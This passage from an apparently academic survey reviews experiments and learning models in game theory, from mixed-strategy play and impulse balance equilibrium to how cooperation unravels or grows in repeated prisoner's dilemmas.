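A cruder test compares equilibrium with a forecast that ignores the payoffs and has every player take each action half the time. Across the ten games, the mean squared gap between forecast and average play is 0.029 for the half-and-half forecast and 0.046 for equilibrium in the first 100 rounds, 0.032 and 0.035 over all 500, and 0.038 and 0.033 in the last 100. Equilibrium therefore predicts average play worse than the half-and-half forecast until players have had a lot of practice, and only slightly better after that.

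Erev, Roth and Slonim (2016), in *Minimax across a population of games*, found a related pattern across the ten games. The further a game's equilibrium was from an even split, the further people's choices were from the equilibrium. This second distance grew by about 0.8 for each unit increase in the first, compared with exactly 1 if everyone had always split their choices evenly.

This helps explain why earlier experimenters disagreed. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so in equilibrium each player chooses heads half the time. People who choose carelessly between heads and tails will also split about evenly, so they will seem to be playing the equilibrium.

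Erev, Roth and Slonim also reported results for another 90 pairs, who saw neither the winning probabilities nor their opponents' choices. These players could not have calculated an equilibrium, yet the relationship between the games was much the same as for players who had all the information. A statistical test rejected equilibrium for 84 of these pairs and for all 90 of the better-informed pairs.

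In one of the ten games, a small departure from equilibrium by player 1 made the equilibrium prediction for player 2 badly wrong. Player 1 wins about 73 percent of rounds by taking A, whatever player 2 does. By taking B, player 1 wins 87 percent if player 2 takes A and 20 percent if player 2 takes B. In equilibrium, player 1 takes A 98.5 percent of the time and player 2 takes A 79 percent of the time. In the last 100 rounds, player 1 took A 86 percent of the time, fairly close to equilibrium, but player 2 took A only 28 percent of the time.

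Player 2 was responding sensibly, because B is better than A for player 2 whenever player 1 chooses B more than about 1.5 percent of the time, and player 1 chose B in 14 percent of rounds. Player 2 had chosen A in 37 percent of the first 100 rounds but chose it less often later, so experience was leading these players away from equilibrium. This movement could eventually reverse if play cycles.

### A rival without learning

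A static model also beat equilibrium, so a learning model that beats it is not necessarily right about learning. Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura built this static model, impulse balance equilibrium, on the idea behind learning-direction theory, that people move towards whatever would have paid better last time. A player who took the worse action feels an impulse towards the other one, equal in strength to the payoff missed. Behaviour is in balance when the average impulses in the two directions are equal.

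Losses count double. The model takes the best payoff that a player can be sure of by sticking to one action, and halves everything above it. In game 31 player 1 can be sure of 35 percent by always taking A, so the payoffs 77, 35, 8 and 48 become 56, 35, 8 and 41.5. Taking B when player 2 takes A now produces an impulse of 48 towards A, while taking A when player 2 takes B produces an impulse of only 6.5 towards B. For player 2, who can be sure of 52 percent by always taking B, the impulses are 35.5 towards B when both take A and 20 towards A when both take B. The balance conditions are

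48(1 − p)q = 6.5p(1 − q) and 35.5pq = 20(1 − p)(1 − q).

Impulse balance predicts p = 0.67 and q = 0.22. The players' actual shares in the last 100 rounds were 0.63 and 0.31, both closer to these predictions than to the equilibrium shares of 0.49 and 0.16. Under impulse balance, each player's share depends on that player's own payoffs, unlike in a Nash equilibrium mix.

In 2008, Selten and Chmura ran an experiment on twelve games with two actions per player. Their 864 subjects played 200 rounds against randomly changing opponents. *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012) reports that impulse balance described average behaviour better than Nash equilibrium and as well as quantal response equilibrium, although it had no free parameter. Two further models, in which players respond to a small sample of past rounds, did better than quantal response equilibrium.

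Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalysed the data in 2011 and corrected some errors. Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worst, but the four alternatives now performed about equally well. They also pointed out that only impulse balance counted losses twice. When they made the other models count losses twice too and applied them to earlier experiments, those models outperformed impulse balance. The ranking of the four alternatives is therefore uncertain.

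In the ten random games, the case for learning is strongest in the early rounds. Impulse balance predicts a single pair of shares for the whole game, and its ENO for the first 100 rounds is 5, compared with 37 for reinforcement learning. For the last 100 rounds, impulse balance has the higher ENO, 31 compared with 13. Someone who wants to predict only experienced players could therefore use a static model instead of a learning model, as long as it is not Nash equilibrium.

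### Professionals in their own game

Even 500 rounds is very little practice compared with a career in sport. A tennis player serving to the left or right, or a footballer taking a penalty, plays something close to a constant-sum game against an opponent who tries to guess the direction.

Researchers cannot calculate the equilibrium shares for these situations because they do not know the payoffs. They can test a weaker prediction, that a player wins equally often with each option. If serving to the left won more points, the server should go left more often, and the receiver would then guard that side until the advantage disappeared. Researchers can also check whether the sequence of choices is random.

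Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied penalty kicks and found that players succeeded equally often in each direction and that their choices were serially independent. Levitt and colleagues report that tennis servers in Grand Slam matches also won equally often on both sides, but switched sides too often for their choices to be random. A broader set of matches showed no excess switching. *Nash at Wimbledon* extended the test to half a million serves. Men's results fitted the theory closely and women's somewhat less so, but both fitted far better than the choices of O'Neill's subjects.

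This is good evidence for the steady-state interpretation of equilibrium, because professionals play the same game for years against opponents who profit from any pattern they find. It is weaker evidence for the mix that equilibrium predicts, because equal success rates are compatible with many different mixes when nobody knows the payoffs.

### Does the skill carry over?

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, tested professional footballers in the laboratory, where the payoffs are known. The first game had the same structure as a penalty kick, with payoffs based on real success rates. The professionals played very close to equilibrium and in no detectable pattern, while college students were far off. The professionals then played O'Neill's card game. The equilibrium shares for the four cards are 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, and the professionals' shares were 39.8, 20.0,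 19.8 and 20.4 percent.

Levitt and colleagues tested how far this result extends. They ran O'Neill's game with 24 students in Arizona, 52 players at the 2006 World Series of Poker and 32 people from three American professional football clubs, nearly all of them players on the roster. Other students and poker players played a two-action game in which, in equilibrium, both sides play a red card two thirds of the time. Each pair played 150 rounds and swapped roles halfway.

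In the two-action game, students played red 61 percent of the time and poker players 56 percent. A test at the 5 percent level rejected equilibrium play for more than half of the individuals in each group. If everyone had been playing the equilibrium mix, it would have rejected about 5 percent. Averages in O'Neill's game were again close to the prediction, but the tests rejected equilibrium for 20 to 45 percent of individuals, depending on the group and role. The footballers' averages were further from equilibrium than those of the students and poker players.

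A good player might depart from equilibrium on purpose to take advantage of a weak opponent. To check this, Levitt and colleagues had 21 poker players face a computer and told them it would play the theoretically correct strategy and exploit any deviation. These players did not play the equilibrium mix either.

Another 13 players faced a computer that chose evenly at random, so they could have gained by deviating from equilibrium. In the two-action game they won 51 percent of the total payoff, though always taking the better action would have won 75 percent. They did better in O'Neill's game, winning 57.5 percent out of a possible 62.5. The two-action result is awkward for learning models as well as for equilibrium, because an opponent whose strategy never changes should be the easiest kind to learn about.

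Levitt and colleagues think it most likely that professionals cannot transfer their skill to an unfamiliar setting. They asked 12 of the footballers whether the card game reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalties. They asked the other 20 directly whether the card game was comparable to penalties, and only five said yes without reservation. Many of these players may also have had little skill to transfer, since few professionals ever take a penalty in a match.

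The two experiments differed in several ways, so the second does not show that the first was wrong. Palacios-Huerta and Volij had Spanish players play 200 rounds in a single role in a university laboratory. The American players faced their own teammates in a locker room, without screens to hide the backs of their cards, and played 75 rounds in each role.

Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, found that the Spanish professionals' mixes shifted over time. Players who used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too seldom in the second, which brought their totals back towards the prediction. Independent random draws would not show this negative correlation between halves. The Spanish players' averages may therefore be so close to the prediction partly because they were keeping a rough count of their own choices and correcting imbalances, which an observant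 opponent could exploit.

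## Does experience teach players to reason backwards from a known end?

The footballers and poker players had years of practice at their own games, but the card game in the experiment was new to them. In experiments on the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, people practise the game itself, and by the end of a session they may have reached the last round 20 or 30 times.

Backward induction predicts defection in every round of every supergame. If people have to learn equilibrium from experience, they may cooperate in the first supergames, but this cooperation should unravel with repetition. When partners usually start defecting in round 10, a player earns more by defecting from round 9. Once most players have learned this, defecting from round 8 earns more, and with enough repetition defection should start in round 1.

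The reputation model of Kreps and colleagues predicts that players will cooperate until cooperation breaks down near the end. If some people really do reciprocate, players will find this out through experience, and the pattern can last. The model doesn't require practice, so beginners should show the pattern too. Learning models predict that behavior will change gradually, and that the speed and stopping point of the change will depend on the payoffs and on the partners people meet.

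### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 ten-round supergames. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices over an intercom and wrote down a reason for each one. In the first five supergames, 18 percent of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then both defected in every round after the first defection. In the last five, 96 percent did.

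Selten and Stoecker also estimated the round in which each student intended to defect first. The average fell from 9.2 in the 13th supergame to 7.4 in the 25th, and it fell in all six groups. The estimates involved some guesswork, because a student whose partner defected first could not carry out the plan. This happened in about a third of cases, and in more than half of those the intended round was not clear from the student's notes.

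In Andreoni and Miller's 1993 experiment, experience seemed to move players away from reasoning backwards. Fourteen people played 20 ten-round supergames, and the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first supergame to 5.5 in the last.

The payoffs can hardly explain the difference. After rescaling, g and l were 1.7 and 1.2 in the German experiment and 1.67 and 1.33 in the American one. But the averages covered different stages of learning. Selten and Stoecker's began with the 13th supergame, when nearly all their students had learned to cooperate, and left out supergames without a cooperative stretch. Andreoni and Miller's included the first supergames, in which people often defected in round 1 or 2.

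### Two kinds of learning

Embrey and colleagues pooled the raw data on 340 subjects from five experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's. Average cooperation rose with experience in every ten-round game and fell in every game of two or four rounds. They then ran their own experiment at New York University, in which 212 students played 20 or 30 supergames. Each student played either four-round or eight-round supergames, with either "easy" payoffs (g = 1, l = 1.42) or "difficult" ones (g = 3, l = 2.83).

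Their explanation of the contradiction depends on threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of 5 cooperates until round 5 begins or either player defects, and defects from then on. A player with a threshold of 1 always defects.

Beginners often don't follow a threshold strategy and may, for example, defect and then go back to cooperating. In the easy eight-round game, 57 percent of play fitted a threshold strategy in the first supergame and 89 percent in the last. In Andreoni and Miller's data, the share rose from 29 to 79 percent.

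Learning to follow a threshold strategy can delay the first defection even if nobody becomes more cooperative. Suppose a player plans to defect from round 5 onward but follows that plan only 60 percent of the time, and sometimes defects too soon. As the mistakes disappear, the average first defection moves later, although the plan has not changed.

Players with threshold strategies also learn to start defecting earlier. Against a partner who will defect from round 5, a player who does the same earns 4, while one who starts in round 4 earns 4 + g. In the easy eight-round game, excluding pairs in which someone defected in round 1, the most common round of first defection moved about one round earlier every ten supergames. The overall average round of first defection was 5.3 in both halves of the experiment because the two kinds of learning cancelled out.

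Figures for pairs that got past round 1 could be misleading, because the number of such pairs grew and the additional ones may have had lower thresholds. But the decline also appears among all pairs. Cooperation fell almost from the start in round 8, after a brief rise in round 7, and after a longer rise in round 6.

Andreoni and Miller's data show the same sequence, although the experiment ended before their players began to cooperate less in round 1. The two older experiments therefore don't conflict. The fit is weaker in the difficult eight-round game, where only 65 percent of play fitted a threshold strategy by the last supergame.

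Defection spread in the order that backward induction would suggest, but the slow pace points to learning from experience. A student who had worked out the whole argument, and expected partners to have done so too, would have defected from round 1 without needing any practice.

### Harder to solve, or worth more?

People usually cooperate more at the start of longer games. A common explanation is limited reasoning, since eight rounds require more steps of backward induction than four. But cooperation is also worth more in a longer game. A player using Grim stops cooperating once the other player defects, so they can lose from cooperating against a defector only once, however long the game. They can gain from mutual cooperation in every round.

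Embrey and colleagues measured this trade-off with a statistic from research on games with random stopping. Suppose the partner uses Grim with probability p and otherwise always defects, and the player considers only these two strategies. In a supergame of H rounds, Grim earns H against Grim and loses l against constant defection, while always defecting earns 1 + g or 0. The two strategies do equally well when pH − (1 − p)l = p(1 + g), which gives

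p = l/(H − 1 + l − g).

This value of p is called the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. It is how confident a player must be in the partner before Grim becomes the better choice. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that made it 41 percent in both the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. If extra steps of reasoning increase cooperation, players should still have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

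The table gives averages for supergames 1–15 and then for supergames 16–30.

| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% | 1.5, then 1.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% | 2.8, then 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% | 1.9, then 1.7 |
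| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% | 5.3, then 5.3 |

First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two matched games. But the gap in the later supergames, 57 against 45 percent, is not negligible, and with only three sessions of each game, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of length. The comparison also assumes that the formula balances harsher payoffs exactly against extra rounds. Still, payoffs clearly matter a great deal. In the later supergames of the eight-round games, first-round cooperation was 57 percent with difficult payoffs and 88 percent with easy ones, although both games require the same number of steps of backward induction.

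A theory in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) also ties cooperation to a game's payoffs and length. In its equilibrium concept, each player chooses a single probability of following Grim at every point in the game. Following Grim with certainty is an equilibrium if H − 1 is at least 2g. This condition fails only for the difficult four-round game, which had the least cooperation. But two players who follow Grim also cooperate in the last round, and hardly anyone did so in the later supergames.

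### Where would unravelling stop?

Thirty supergames are too few to show whether defection would eventually reach round 1. Selten and Stoecker used three probabilities to model how players change the round in which they plan to defect. A player whose partner defected first moves the planned defection one round earlier with probability α. If both defected at the same time, the player moves it one round earlier with probability β. A player who defected first moves it one round later with probability γ, since the partner might have cooperated for longer.

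Selten and Stoecker calculated what would happen in a very large population of identical players who all start with no plan to defect. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, nearly all planned defections stay permanently in the last three rounds if α is 0.355, but move to the first three if α is 0.356. In a small group, the model implies that cooperation must eventually disappear, because the latest round in which any player plans to defect can never move later. They warned that rare exceptions to their rules might prevent this. A trend over a dozen supergames is therefore a poor guide to where play will end up.

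Embrey and colleagues fitted a belief-learning model to each student separately. In this model, a student keeps a tally of the strategies that past partners seem to have used and tends to choose strategies that do well against that mix of strategies. The student also makes mistakes in carrying out the chosen strategy, and these mistakes can become rarer with practice.

They used the estimates to simulate 1,000 supergames. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent after long experience, although it was slowly declining. By the end, cooperation in round 5 had fallen to 9 percent. In the other three games, overall cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. This is a bold extrapolation for the difficult eight-round game, since 58 percent of the real students were still cooperating in round 1 of the 30th supergame.

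Embrey and colleagues also simulated how students from the easy eight-round game would have played with the difficult payoffs. Simulated cooperation fell below 10 percent within 50 supergames, so the payoffs explain the difference in speed better than how the two groups learned. Players who defected somewhat too late with the easy payoffs lost little on average and had little reason to change, whereas always defecting was the best strategy with the difficult payoffs from the first supergame on.

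### Twenty days of play

Mao and colleagues ran an experiment long enough to check such forecasts. They recruited 113 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play 20 ten-round supergames a day on 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. The 94 who finished played about 375 supergames each and earned $107 on average. Both g and l were 1, which favours cooperation.

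During the first week, play unravelled much as in shorter experiments, with cooperation falling in rounds 9 and 10. After day 7, the distribution of first defections stopped changing significantly from day to day. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent throughout.

In at least 80 percent of their supergames from day 7 on, 36 of the 94 players cooperated until their partner defected. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. If 40 percent of people are resilient cooperators and pairs form at random, 16 percent of pairs will consist of two of them. This agrees with the 15 to 20 percent of supergames in which nobody defected. In early supergames, most of the other 58 players also cooperated for as long as their partner did, but in later ones they switched to defecting in one of the last few rounds.

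Resilient cooperators can stop unravelling among selfish players. Suppose that 40 percent of partners are resilient and everyone else defects from round 8. A player who defects from round 7 earns 8 against either type. A player who waits until round 10 earns 11 against a resilient cooperator and 6 against the others, also an average of 8. If the others defected from round 7, waiting until round 10 would be better than defecting from round 6. Thresholds should therefore not fall much below 8, and the non-resilient players' average threshold in the stable period was 8.2.

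A much smaller share of resilient cooperators could be enough to prevent complete unravelling. Even if everyone else always defects, waiting until the last round to defect is better than always defecting when more than l/(9 + l) of partners are resilient, which is 10 percent when l = 1. Mao and colleagues found almost the same tipping point in simulations where the other players learned by a noisy form of fictitious play. With 40 percent resilient cooperators, cooperation remained stable for 4,000 supergames.

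These simulations assume that resilient cooperators never give up, so they cannot test whether that is true. The result also comes from a single population, in which people may have expected to meet again. Each session had fewer than 60 players, so over the month a player would have met each of the others about seven times, though always anonymously. Some players may have cooperated to keep the whole group cooperative.

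Mao and colleagues contrasted their result with an earlier draft by Embrey and colleagues, which they said had concluded that cooperation would eventually unravel to zero. The later version allows that cooperation may settle above zero, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. They still differ on how much cooperative people matter. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, unravelling changed only a little.

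### Why some people never defect first

Defecting in the last round requires no backward induction. Resilient cooperators had reached that round hundreds of times and had often seen partners defect in it or earlier, so shallow reasoning is unlikely to explain their cooperation. In an exit survey, 38 players reported that they had deliberately resisted the temptation to defect first, and 33 of them were among the 36 whom Mao and colleagues had identified as resilient cooperators from their choices. Three of Selten and Stoecker's students had also written that, on principle, they never intended to defect.

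Preferences are a more plausible explanation. Some of Mao and colleagues' players mentioned their partner's welfare, fairness or guilt. But others thought cooperation was in their own long-run interest, and some described a rule of cooperating unless the partner defected, which could be a habit. Mao and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate these motives.

Even a weak preference might have been enough, because cooperating to the end cost little. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5 points a round. If 40 percent of players are resilient and all the others defect from round 9, a resilient cooperator averages 46.4 points per supergame and the others average 47.6, less than 3 percent more. Mao and colleagues call the cost substantial, and the gap in earnings was statistically clear on every day after the first. But the experiment does not show how many people would keep cooperating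 if it cost them much more.

Some players began with generous intentions but did not keep them. One wrote of being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, seeing the daily bonus fall, and then defecting from round 10, later from round 9 and finally from round 8. In a one-session experiment, such players would have looked like committed cooperators.

Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 tended to fall during each day's session and recover overnight. Between the last supergame of one day and the first of the next, it rose by 17 percentage points in round 9 and 14 in round 10. Players are unlikely to have forgotten by the next afternoon that defecting late in the game raises their payoff. The recovery looks more like a habit of cooperating that weakens during a session and then returns. Mao and colleagues' learning model did not reproduce this recovery.

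### Testing the reputation model

Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model by changing whom people might be playing against. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, describes the four conditions. In the first two, people had a 50 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat. In the third, they played ten-round supergames with human partners only, and in the fourth they played 200 one-shot games against changing opponents. Cooperation was highest in the 50 percent condition and lowest in the one-shot games, as the model predicts.

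Andreoni and Miller also found that cooperation among strangers persisted through all 200 one-shot games. They concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic, so the reputations in the longer games are "well-deserved". The model needs independent evidence like this that the types players suspect are real.

Other results fit the model less well. Selten and Stoecker objected that it predicts even beginners will cooperate and then defect near the end, whereas their students had to learn to cooperate first and only later discovered the advantage of late defection. In a version where players took turns, Caleb Cox and three colleagues (2015) showed first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have reduced the uncertainty that sustains cooperation in the model, but cooperation increased.

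John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) had teams of two choose together and recorded their discussions. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, but did not consider that their opponents might be doing the same. This is one step of reasoning applied to past experience. If both sides repeat it in every supergame, defection will move earlier without anyone working back from the last round to the first. Cooperation unraveled faster among teams than among individuals, although some of it survived.

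### Noisy payoffs

If people learn to cooperate or defect from experience, slowing their learning should change how much they cooperate. Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), in *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, slowed learning by adding randomness to the payoffs. Psychologists had long known that people learn more slowly when an action is rewarded only some of the time.

In one version of the game, mutual cooperation paid each player 10.5 cents. In the noisy version, it gave each a 10.5 percent chance of winning a dollar. The other payoffs also became lotteries, with the average value of every outcome unchanged. Players always saw what their partner had chosen. One group of 172 people played 200 one-shot games against changing partners, and another 198 played 20 ten-round supergames.

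People mainly learn to defect when their partners change. Cooperation fell to about 10 percent within 20 rounds when payoffs were certain, but took 180 rounds to fall that far when payoffs were noisy. People with a fixed partner learn to cooperate in the early rounds. First-round cooperation rose from 61 to 93 percent between the first and last supergames with certain payoffs, but only from 40 to 48 percent with noisy ones.

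Noise therefore increased cooperation among strangers and reduced it between partners. Slower learning can explain both effects, which a general dislike of risk cannot easily do. In the repeated game, slow learning also reinforces itself, because a player whose partner is slow to start cooperating gains less from cooperating and has less reason to learn it.

Bereby-Meyer and Roth added a control condition in which players' payoffs were certain, but players also saw the results of lotteries that did not affect their pay. First-round cooperation between partners rose from 61 to 92 percent, as it did without the lotteries. The extra information therefore did not explain why cooperation had been held back.

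Individual choices suggest that winning or losing the lottery affected whether players cooperated. After both partners had cooperated in the noisy game, players who had won their lottery cooperated again 83 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who had won nothing. When the lottery did not affect their pay, the figures were 87 and 85 percent. Players could see their partner's choice, so a player who cared only about predicting the partner would have had no reason to react to the lottery.

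The noisy group cooperated less even in the first round, before anyone had experience to learn from, so slower learning does not explain all of the difference between the groups. To check whether this early gap mattered, Bereby-Meyer and Roth compared sessions in which half of the players had cooperated at the start, and still found that players learned to cooperate only when payoffs were certain.

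Envy was not the cause either. After mutual cooperation, players who had lost their lottery while their partner won cooperated again 79 percent of the time, almost as often as when both had won (81 percent). This also fits poorly with the simplest reinforcement rule, in which only a player's own payoff matters. Seeing a partner win after mutual cooperation may also encourage players to cooperate again.

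Experience in a different setting can also increase cooperation. Cheng and Zhao (2025), in *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma*, had people play both in separate rounds and in continuous time, where players can respond to a defection almost immediately. People who played in continuous time first cooperated significantly more in the later round-by-round games. Playing in separate rounds first did not reduce cooperation in continuous time.

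## Which outcome emerges when a repeated game has many equilibria?

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, equilibrium theory predicts a single outcome, and researchers dispute whether experience leads people to it. When the game stops at random, the folk theorem often allows patient players many equilibria, from constant cooperation to constant defection and almost anything in between. A learning model that could predict which of these a group will reach would fill a gap in equilibrium analysis.

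### Two thresholds for cooperation

Cooperation can be an equilibrium, with both players using Grim, when δ is at least g/(1 + g). The condition does not depend on l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, because in equilibrium each player is certain that the partner will cooperate.

Two strangers in a laboratory have no such certainty. Even if they know the rules and payoffs perfectly, they face strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the other player will do. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to use Grim or to defect always, and is choosing between the same two strategies. Grim earns 1/(1 − δ) on average against Grim and −l against constant defection. Always defecting earns 1 + g or 0. With equal chances, Grim is better if

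1/(1 − δ) − l > 1 + g, which means δ > (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

Economists then call cooperation risk dominant. When g = l = 0.5, cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 1/3 and risk dominant at δ = 1/2. If l rises to 2, cooperation still becomes an equilibrium at δ = 1/3, but it is not risk dominant until δ exceeds 0.71.

The even split sets how much doubt cooperation must withstand, and is not an estimate of how many people use each strategy. The basin of attraction that Embrey and colleagues calculated for games of fixed length also measures how much doubt cooperation can withstand. If the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), replaces the fixed number H in their calculation, cooperation is risk dominant when a player needs less than 50 percent confidence in the partner to prefer Grim.

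In the data that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled for their survey, raising l by 1 lowered first-round cooperation by about 6 percentage points in people's first supergame and 8 points in their seventh. If people thought only about the equilibrium condition, l would not affect their choices.

### Cooperation with experience

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested games on different sides of the two thresholds. The 266 students at New York University earned 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 12 for cooperating with a defector and 25 for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation earned them 32, 40 or 48 points, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. Each of the six combinations had three sessions. Students played for about 50 minutes, with a randomly chosen partner for each supergame, and completed between 23 and 77 supergames.

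The percentages in the table are first-round cooperation rates from the working paper on the same experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2007).

| δ | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Cooperation an equilibrium? | Risk dominant? | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No | No | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | Yes | No | 54% | 19% |
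| 1/2 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | Yes | No | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 85% |

In the first supergame, cooperation rates were largely unrelated to the thresholds. When mutual cooperation paid 40, students even cooperated less when δ was higher, although the difference was not statistically significant. Over the whole session, cooperation rose with both δ and the payoff from mutual cooperation.

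To see the effect of practice, Dal Bó and Fréchette compared supergames that began in the first ten rounds of a session with those that began in rounds 111 to 120. First-round cooperation fell from 29 to 5.5 percent where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and from 31 to 22 percent where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. It rose only where cooperation was risk dominant, from 47 to 71 percent.

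However, in three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, students cooperated less in the last supergame than in the first. The most favourable game, with δ = 3/4 and a payoff of 48, was the only one that reached high cooperation in all three of its sessions.

In every treatment, students were more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore fitted a belief-learning model to each student. In this model, the student counts how many past partners began with cooperation, treats them as Grim players and the rest as constant defectors, and tends to choose whichever strategy does better against that mix. Over 1,000 simulated supergames, cooperation fell close to one-shot levels wherever it was not risk dominant, and reached almost 100 percent in the most favourable game. With δ = 1/2 and a payoff of 48, cooperation stayed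 between 40 and 50 percent. Because the model's parameters were estimated from the same students, the simulations extend the experiment but do not test whether the model can predict the results of a new experiment.

The growing effect of δ also appears in the data that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled from 15 papers, so it is not specific to one laboratory.

### A model in which people learn how to begin

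Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried to predict the level of cooperation in a session without using data on how its participants played. They assembled 161 sessions from 17 papers, with 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. Cooperation averaged 10.5 percent where it could not be an equilibrium, 18.6 percent where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6 percent where it was risk dominant.

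These averages suggest that strategic uncertainty matters more than whether a cooperative equilibrium exists. But 53.6 percent is far from full cooperation, so the thresholds still leave much unexplained. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder measured how far δ lies above or below the risk-dominance threshold:

Δ = δ − (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

During a session, first-round cooperation tended to fall if Δ was below 0 and rise if Δ was above 0.15. Between those values, cooperation stayed at around 50 percent.

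Behavior after the first round varied much less from game to game. Players cooperated 97 percent of the time after both had cooperated, 5 percent after both had defected, and about a third of the time after only one had cooperated, whichever player they were. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided the data at Δ = 0.13, first-round cooperation was 32 percent in games with a lower Δ and 70 percent in games with a higher one, but cooperation after mutual cooperation was 95 and 97 percent. The first-round outcome explained 58 percent of the variation in how much people cooperated in the rest of a supergame. Adding δ, g, l and Δ raised this by less than one percentage point.

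Their model therefore lets people learn only how to begin. A player cooperates in the first round of a supergame with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(a + bΔ + E))).

Here a and b are constants, and E is the player's experience, which starts at 0. After each supergame, E rises by λ times the player's total payoff from it if the player began by cooperating, and falls by λ times that payoff if the player began by defecting. (This λ is the strength of learning, not the precision parameter of quantal response equilibrium.) In rounds after the first, the player cooperates with one of three fixed probabilities, depending on whether both, one or neither of the players cooperated in the previous round. The model has six parameters, and the average estimates are a = −0.268, b = 1.291, λ = 0.182 and probabilities of 99.5, 35.5 and 1.2 percent.

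Suppose g = l = 2 and δ = 0.8, so Δ = 0. A beginner has a 43.3 percent chance of starting the first supergame with cooperation. If that supergame lasts the expected five rounds and both players cooperate throughout, each earns 5 and E becomes 0.91. The chance of starting the next supergame with cooperation then rises to 65.6 percent.

If the player defects on a cooperator in the first round and both defect in the other four, the player earns 1 + g = 3. E becomes about −0.55, and the player's probability of cooperating falls to 30.6 percent. The partner, who cooperated once and lost 2, also becomes less likely to cooperate, with a probability of about 35 percent. If both had defected in all five rounds, they would have earned 0 and learned nothing.

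The rule uses the total payoff, so players learn more from long supergames than from short ones. A player who cooperates at the start can earn more the longer the supergame lasts, while a player who defects on a cooperator gains immediately. The model therefore reproduces the finding that people cooperate more when supergames happen to last longer than expected. A version that used the average payoff per round fitted worse.

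Δ has a small direct effect compared with experience. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 increases a beginner's probability of cooperating only from 43 to 53 percent. In the model, experience accounts for about 88 percent of the differences in first-round cooperation between treatments by the last supergame. Risk dominance matters mainly because it affects whether starting with cooperation is profitable, and players do not have to calculate it.

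### How well the model predicts

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted play in a session by simulating a large population that played the same number of supergames, of the same lengths. Roth and Erev needed people's actual early choices to start their simulations, but Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model predicts early choices too, using parameters estimated from other sessions.

The competing models were three machine-learning methods (lasso, support vector regression and boosted trees) and a regression that used only Δ. Besides Δ, the machine-learning methods used the payoffs, δ, and the number and lengths of the supergames. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting a session's average cooperation on three tasks. In the first column, the models predicted sessions left out of the estimation. In the second, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided the games into five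 groups by Δ and the equilibrium threshold, and predicted each group from the other four. In the third, they used the first halves of some sessions to predict the second halves of others.

| Method | New sessions | New group of games | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 0.0517 | 0.0885 | 0.0695 |
| Regression on Δ | 0.0189 | 0.0255 | 0.0281 |
| Best machine-learning method | 0.0143 | 0.0235 | 0.0254 |
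| Learning model | 0.0138 | 0.0177 | 0.0220 |

An error of 0.0138 corresponds to a typical miss of about 12 percentage points. The learning model predicted significantly better than the regression on all three tasks. For new sessions, its advantage over machine learning was not significant. On the other two tasks, it predicted significantly better than every machine-learning method except the best one, and its advantage over that one narrowly missed significance.

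The best method differed each time, and nobody could have known in advance which to pick. Boosted trees predicted second halves better than the other machine-learning methods did, but on a new group of games their error was 0.0454, more than twice that of the six-parameter learning model. The learning model carries over to unfamiliar games more reliably, probably because it includes an assumption about why cooperation changes.

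The learning model is less impressive at predicting individuals. In a separate test, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used each person's past choices to predict the next one. The model was right 87.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for predicting that people would repeat their last action. Boosted trees reached 90.8 percent, so people's behaviour contains regularities that the model misses.

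### When chance decides

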